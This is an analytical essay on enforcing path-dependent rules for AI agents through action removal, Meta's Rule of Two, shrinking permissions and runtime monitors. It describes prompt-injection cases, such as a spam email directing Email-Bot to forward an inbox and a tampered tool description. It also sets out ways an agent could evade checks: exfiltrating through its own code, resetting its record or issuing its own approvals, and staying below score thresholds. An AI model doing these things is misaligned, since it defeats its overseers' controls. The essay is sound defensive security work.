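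Rules that cover several agents need a record that is correct at each decision. Suppose one agent reads merger data while another proposes a trade in the same company. If the shared record takes a second to update, the trade may go through. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's engine could miss violations in this way when many agents run at once. FORGE waits until its record includes everything that may have influenced the action, which prevents such misses but adds some delay. An organization must also decide what happens if the checking software stops working. Kaptein and colleagues recommend blocking all actions wherever regulations require a guarantee.

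When a subordinate agent finishes its work, the delegating agent's record should be updated with at least the highest sensitivity the subordinate encountered and any information barriers it touched. Otherwise the company's assistant could have another agent read the financial data, receive the figures in its reply, and send them out with its own bit still at 0.

A score of 0.7 should mean that violations occur in 70% of such cases, but checking this would take a large set of runs in which people had marked the violations. Kaptein and colleagues say that no such data exist at the necessary scale, and Kyvvu's engine treats its scores as levels of severity instead. In the earlier table, the 0.5 for customer records is 2 divided by 4 and does not measure how often such emails do harm.

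Combining the scores may lead the software to block an action that every rule scored low. If ten rules each give an action a score of 0.1, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The formula is also only valid if the rules' violations are independent. If two rules each give a score of 0.5 because of the same sensitive file, the formula counts the file twice and produces a combined score of 0.75.

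An organization can avoid most of these scoring difficulties by using rules that return only 0 or 1, which Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to do. Intermediate scores could also let an agent work towards a forbidden result while staying below the threshold at every step. Kaptein and colleagues think current agents are unlikely to plan this way, but find it more plausible for an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores.

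## Enforcing path-dependent rules by removing actions

If the report-writing assistant can't send external email, it can't send any after reading financial data. Fixed permissions can therefore prevent every violation of the company's rule. Kaptein and colleagues appear to deny this, claiming that access control can prevent categories of actions but not sequences, and that no access restriction can enforce a rule whose violation depends on earlier steps. But they also point out that withholding an action rules out every path that contains it, which includes any forbidden sequence with that action as a step.

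Their claim is correct for exact enforcement, since no fixed allowed set can be both sound and transparent for the company's rule. But it is wrong if enforcement only has to be sound, because removing external email prevents every violation. An empty allowed set, which blocks every action, is also sound, though Ray calls such a gate vacuous. Kaptein and colleagues want to maximize completed work within a risk budget, so they may have had exact enforcement in mind.

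### The removal condition

The definitions determine whether a removal is sound. Let *R* be the set of removed action types, and let types(*p*) be the set of action types in a path *p*. Assume that every action passes through the enforcement point and that the agent can't change *R*.

1. Under fixed permissions, a path can run to its end exactly when none of its steps has a removed type, so types(*p*) ∩ *R* = ∅.
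2. Enforcement is sound exactly when no violating path can run to its end.
3. A removal is therefore sound exactly when types(*p*) ∩ *R* ≠ ∅ for every violating path *p*.

The removed action types must include at least one from every violating path. If a path contains none of them, an agent could follow it without being refused. That would break soundness even if no agent ever followed the path in practice, because soundness covers every path an agent could propose, including those an attacker chooses.

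Every path that breaks the company's rule contains both "read financial data" and "send external email", so removing either type is sound. Removing the other four types instead would still let the assistant break the rule by reading the figures and then emailing them outside the company.

The condition doesn't depend on the order of the steps, so an administrator can apply it without predicting what the agent will do. However, the removal also blocks compliant paths that contain the same types of action in a different order.

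Removing actions can soundly enforce some rules that no gate can enforce exactly. In Ray's example, a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Every violating path contains a payment, so an agent that can't make payments can't break the rule. But removal can't enforce a rule that the assistant must post at least one summary per task, because an assistant that does nothing breaks that rule without taking any action that could be removed.

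### The smallest removals for two rules

Suppose the company adds a second rule that the assistant must not fetch web pages once it has read customer records, because a web address can carry information out of the company. Every path that breaks this rule contains "read customer records" and "fetch web pages". The two rules have no action type in common, so the company has to remove at least two types, one for each rule. There are four ways to do this.

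| Removed types | Work the assistant can still do |
|---|---|
| External email and web pages | Analyze both databases and report to colleagues |
| External email and customer records | Compare the company's finances with competitors' prices and report to colleagues |
| Financial data and web pages | Write to clients about their accounts |
| Financial data and customer records | Send outsiders a summary of public information |

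The answer changes if the second rule instead forbids external email after the assistant has fetched a web page. Both rules then involve external email, so removing it is enough. The alternative is to remove both financial data and web pages. Removing external email blocks at most 24 compliant tasks, while the alternative blocks at least the 34 that use financial data without sending email.

Removing the fewest action types doesn't always disrupt the least work, because one type may be needed for more work than two others combined. With six action types there are only 64 possible removals, so a program can check them all. Finding the smallest sound removal is an example of the hitting set problem, and no known method solves every large case of it quickly. An organization with hundreds of tools might have to accept a removal that is sound but not the smallest.

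### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies similar reasoning to prompt injection. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta based the rule on two earlier ideas. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, written for programmers on Google's open-source browser project, allows code to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), by a programmer who writes about AI security, describes how an attacker could steal data when an agent combines private data, untrusted content and external communication. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes of state,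 such as deleting a file or making a purchase.

Meta describes an attack in which a spam email tells an agent called Email-Bot to collect the private contents of its user's inbox and forward them. The attack requires all three properties, so a developer can prevent it by removing any one of them. Meta gives examples of removing each one.

| Property the developer restricts | Email-Bot | Another agent |
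|---|---|---|
| [A] Untrustworthy inputs | Processes email only from trusted senders | A coding agent on internal systems filters its sources by author |
| [B] Sensitive access | Works in a test environment without sensitive data | A web research agent uses an isolated browser with no saved sessions |
| [C] State change or external communication | Emails only trusted recipients, or waits for a person to check the draft | A travel assistant asks the user to confirm bookings and opens only web addresses from trusted sources |

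Most of these examples limit inputs or add human approval rather than removing an action type altogether, so the protection depends on a list of trusted parties or on a careful reviewer. An email from a close friend might quote a stranger's text, and Meta warns that a user may blindly confirm a request.

If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta says the agent shouldn't work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to validate them. Starting a new session with a fresh context can avoid this requirement, because the limit applies to each session separately.

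The report-writing assistant has all three properties because it fetches web pages, reads confidential data and sends external email. But following the Rule of Two wouldn't enforce the company's rule. A session without web access or other untrusted text satisfies the Rule of Two, yet the assistant could still read the latest revenue figures and email them to an investor. The Rule of Two addresses attacks through planted text, while the company's 6 violations come from employees' own requests. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the Rule of Two doesn't cover.

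### Willison's objection to the Rule of Two

Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised the rule but objected to that label for [A] and [C]. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm even without access to private systems or sensitive data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

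If some harmful paths need only [A] and [C], removing [B] doesn't stop them. The developer then has to remove either untrustworthy inputs [A] or the ability to change state and communicate [C], so "choose any two" is no longer correct.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers access to any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can write to and communicate with only those systems that don't matter to its user's security. For example, it might work in a tight sandbox or be isolated from production systems. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

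This reply answers much of the objection, because an agent that can delete a company's live database has [B] even if it can't read private data. But the reply defines which systems matter by the consequences for the agent's user. Meta's web research agent fills out forms and sends requests to arbitrary addresses, so planted text could make it submit spam or false complaints to other people's websites, even if it were isolated from its user's accounts. Meta lists the spread of spam among the threats the rule doesn't cover.

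Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice available in November 2025. His post also discusses a paper in which researchers tested 12 published defences with attacks they could keep revising. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

### Four designs on the same 100 tasks

The company could remove external email, remove financial data, check each email against the assistant's earlier steps, or divide the work between two agents. A comparison of these designs on the 100 tasks depends on several assumptions:

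- As before, each of the 94 compliant tasks counts as 1 and each of the 6 that break the rule counts as 0.
- Each task starts without any information from earlier tasks.
- Every external email passes through the mail tool, where the company can refuse it.
- A compliant task fails if the assistant loses an action it needs, and the assistant doesn't respond to a refusal by breaking the rule in another way.
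- Each of the 6 tasks that break the rule has one read of financial data. The path-aware check misses each read with a probability of 10%, and it never blocks a compliant email.
- With two agents, someone assigns every compliant task to an agent that can do it, and no information passes between the agents.

| Design | Compliant tasks completed | Compliant tasks lost | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
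| Remove external email | 70 | 24 | 0 |
| Remove financial data | 60 | 34 | 0 |
| Check emails against earlier steps | 94 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Use two separate agents | 94 | 0 | 0 |

The check lets through 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 violations on average. If its misses are independent, the chance of at least one violation in the 100 tasks is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If the misses have a common cause, such as a mislabelled folder, the average is the same but several violations may occur together. Compared with this check, removing external email is worthwhile only if the harm from one violation exceeds the benefit of 40 compliant tasks.

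The table may understate the violations possible after removing "read financial data", because the assistant could still find revenue figures that someone had saved in the customer database. If it could get the figures that way in 10% of the 6 tasks, this design would also allow 0.6 violations on average. Removing external email doesn't have this weakness, because it works wherever the figures are stored.

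In the last design, one agent has every action type except external email, and the other has every type except financial data. Every violating path includes both types, so neither agent can break the rule alone. The first agent handles the 34 tasks that use financial data, the second handles the 24 that send external email, and either can do the remaining 36. Choosing an allowed set for each task also preserved all 94 compliant tasks in the best case, but a mistaken grant could give one agent both action types. With two fixed sets, a task assigned to the wrong agent fails but doesn't cause a violation.

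This works only if nothing can pass between the agents. Otherwise, the company has to apply the removal condition to the two agents together, and together they have all six action types. For example, the first agent can post last quarter's margins to the messaging system. If the second agent takes its instructions from the same channel, it could include those margins in an email to a client. An employee could also paste the figures into a request to the second agent.

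### Permissions that shrink during a task

The company can also keep one agent and reduce its allowed set during the task. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that works this way. The monitor keeps a set *C* of the tools that the agent currently holds, and a call goes ahead only if its tool is in *C*. The set changes as follows:

- After a trusted input *v*, *C* becomes *C* ∪ *G*(*v*), where *G*(*v*) is the set of tools that the input grants.
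- After an untrusted read, *C* becomes *C* \ *U*, where *U* is a fixed set of tools to withdraw.
- After any other step, *C* stays the same.

In the paper's example, an agent that summarizes email starts with two tools, an inbox reader and Fetch. It reads an email containing an instruction to call Fetch. The call goes ahead if *U* is empty, but if *U* contains Fetch, reading the email withdraws the tool and the monitor refuses the call.

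For the company's rule, the trigger is a read of financial data and *U* contains "send external email". The assistant starts with six action types and has five after its first such read. As with Progent's updates, each check is ordinary access control, since it looks up a type in a list, but the rule enforced is path-dependent because the list changes with the assistant's earlier actions. This method makes the same decisions as the check with one bit of memory, so it is sound and transparent for this rule.

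Whether access restrictions can enforce the rule exactly therefore depends on whether they include sets of allowed actions that change with the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues' formula for access control excludes such sets by definition, because it does not include the agent's path. Elsewhere they more carefully describe access control as ignoring earlier steps "at least in most implementations".

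A set of allowed action types that only shrinks can exactly enforce a rule about those types if every type that becomes forbidden stays forbidden for the rest of the task. The software starts with the types that are acceptable at the beginning and removes each one when it becomes forbidden. The company's rule meets this condition. So does the Chinese Wall, if opening each company's files counts as a separate type, because opening one oil company's files permanently rules out opening its competitor's. A rule that requires approval before sending an email does not meet it, because approval makes a forbidden action acceptable.

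Meta describes a similar one-way switch. An agent starts with [A] and [C], so it can use the internet but can't access sensitive systems or data. Before it uses internal systems, the software disables its external communication. The session includes all three properties, but the agent can't send anything out after it has obtained sensitive data. The first phase must not leave anything running that could send data out later, such as a scheduled job that emails the contents of a folder.

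The software should withdraw external email before it starts a read of financial data, because a model can propose several calls in one response, and the read and an email might run at almost the same time. If the read then fails, the assistant has lost external email without having seen any financial data. This doesn't break the rule, but the software may refuse a compliant email unless it restores the permission.

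A company might also withdraw permissions gradually for reasons other than a sensitive read. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) presents IntentCap, which gives an agent short-lived permissions for its current task. A language model drafts them from the user's request, the workflow's instructions, the tool descriptions and the agent's environment. Each source controls particular parts of a permission, and combining the sources can only narrow it. Ordinary code then checks the result before any action takes effect. The paper reports that IntentCap blocked the violations in its tests without rejecting legitimate actions.

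Shrinking permissions can still make an agent much less useful if the trigger occurs early in most tasks. In the FORGE tests, the FIDES policy, which blocks consequential calls after an untrusted read, cut clean utility by more than half. An agent that has to read its email before doing anything else would lose those calls at the start, which would reduce its usefulness nearly as much as never allowing them.

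### Rules for which removal is too blunt

For some rules, the removal condition requires taking away the very action that the rule is meant to regulate.

| Rule | A violating path | What a sound removal takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $1,000 a day | Eleven payments of $100 | All payments |
| Obtain approval before each external email | One email without approval | All external email, including approved email |
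| Authenticate a customer before opening the account | Opening the account first | All access to accounts |
| Send nothing after the user revokes access | Revocation, then an email | All email, including email before revocation |
| Take no more than 100 steps | 101 calculations | Every action type |

The spending cap shows why narrower tools don't solve the problem. The company could replace its payment tool with one that pays at most $100 at a time, but eleven $100 payments would still exceed the cap. With a fixed allowed set, the company can prevent this only by removing the smaller tool too.

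The limit on steps is the most extreme case. Kaptein and colleagues propose a rule whose score rises with the length of the path and reaches 1 at a maximum length. Any action type can make the path too long if the agent repeats it often enough. A sound restriction must therefore remove every type, which leaves the agent unable to act.

In the revocation example, the user takes one step in the path. Removing the user's ability to revoke access would prevent all the violating paths, but it would defeat the purpose of the rule. The company can sensibly remove only the agent's actions.

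A small amount of memory avoids most of these losses. It does so for the spending caps and revocation rules in Ray's narrower language, which also covers authentication before access. A daily cap also needs a trusted clock, because an agent that could choose the date of a payment could exceed the cap by dating one day's payments across several days.

Permissions that run out with use are a compromise between removing an action and allowing it freely. *SafeHarness* (2026) issues a token for each tool the agent may use, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. Each successful call consumes one use, and calls are refused once the token expires or has no uses left. If a tool can pay at most $100 per call, a token with ten uses would cap total spending at $1,000. This enforcement is sound but not transparent, since it would also refuse a single payment of $150, which the cap permits.

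The software has to account for calls that fail or whose outcome is unknown. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for rules that depend on earlier steps. Its monitor counts each attempt against the quota as soon as it admits the call, and never reverses the count. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 cap attempts three payments of $300 and one fails. It has spent $600, but the record shows $900, so the monitor refuses another $300 payment even though the cap would permit it. Counting only reported successes would avoid that refusal but could allow overspending if a payment went through and its confirmation was lost.

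Enforcing a rule that requires a check before an action takes an allowed set that can grow. The assistant could start without permission to send external email and gain it when someone approves a draft. The company should limit that permission to the approved draft and withdraw it after one use. Otherwise, the assistant could use an approval for a delivery notice to send something else.

### Why runtime evaluation needs fixed removals

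A path-aware check can replace some removals, but it still requires others. Suppose the check blocks external email after the assistant reads financial data, but the assistant can also run programs with network access. The assistant can then read the data and send it out through its own program, without triggering the check on the mail tool.

The removal condition extends to this case. Enforcement is sound only if every violating path contains either a removed type or a step that the check can refuse before the violation happens. In the path through the program, the only step that reaches the check is the read of financial data, when the software can't yet determine whether the assistant will later send the figures through its program. To prevent every violation, it would have to refuse all such reads and lose the 34 tasks that need them. Removing network access from the programs loses far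 fewer tasks if those programs only do calculations.

Kaptein and colleagues similarly say that, for high-risk uses of their method, an organization must limit the agent's ability to run code or confine the code to a controlled environment, and must do so in the infrastructure rather than in the rules. Their method for enforcing path-dependent rules therefore relies on an access restriction.

The rule-checking software may also miss that a program reads data and sends an email if it treats the whole program as one step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest an environment that exposes each of the program's requests to the operating system as a separate step, but they consider connecting it to the rule-checking software an open engineering problem. Until an organization has such an environment, removing the program's access to data or to the network is more dependable.

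The agent must also be unable to change the check or the record it uses. *Agenra* assumes that the agent can propose calls but can't alter the rules, add values to the trusted record or issue approvals. These are fixed removals too. If the assistant could reset the bit that records a financial read, it could send the figures without the software detecting a violation. If it could issue approvals, it could get past any rule that requires one.

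Both methods also depend on tools doing only what their developers declare. A tool labelled "read customer records" might secretly email a copy of each record, and neither a fixed allowed set nor a check on earlier steps would detect it. *SafeHarness* addresses a related attack in which someone changes a tool's description, for example by adding an instruction to copy every email to an outside address. It signs each description when the developer registers the tool and blocks calls if the signature no longer matches. This does not detect harmful changes to the tool's code.

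A system can apply fixed permissions first and check the path only for the actions those permissions allow. Kaptein and colleagues note that their engine can evaluate rules about the agent and the action type before it consults the record of earlier steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends limiting an agent's permissions by its role, then giving it only the tools each step needs within those limits. An agent doing a calculation then has no email tool, so planted text cannot make it send email.

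The company could permanently remove the report-writing assistant's ability to edit rules or records, along with network access for any code the assistant runs and other routes out of the company. It could initially allow the assistant to use both financial data and external email, then remove email before the assistant first reads financial data. If the permanent removals close every other route out and the company labels its financial data correctly, the assistant can complete all 94 compliant tasks without committing any of the 6 violations.
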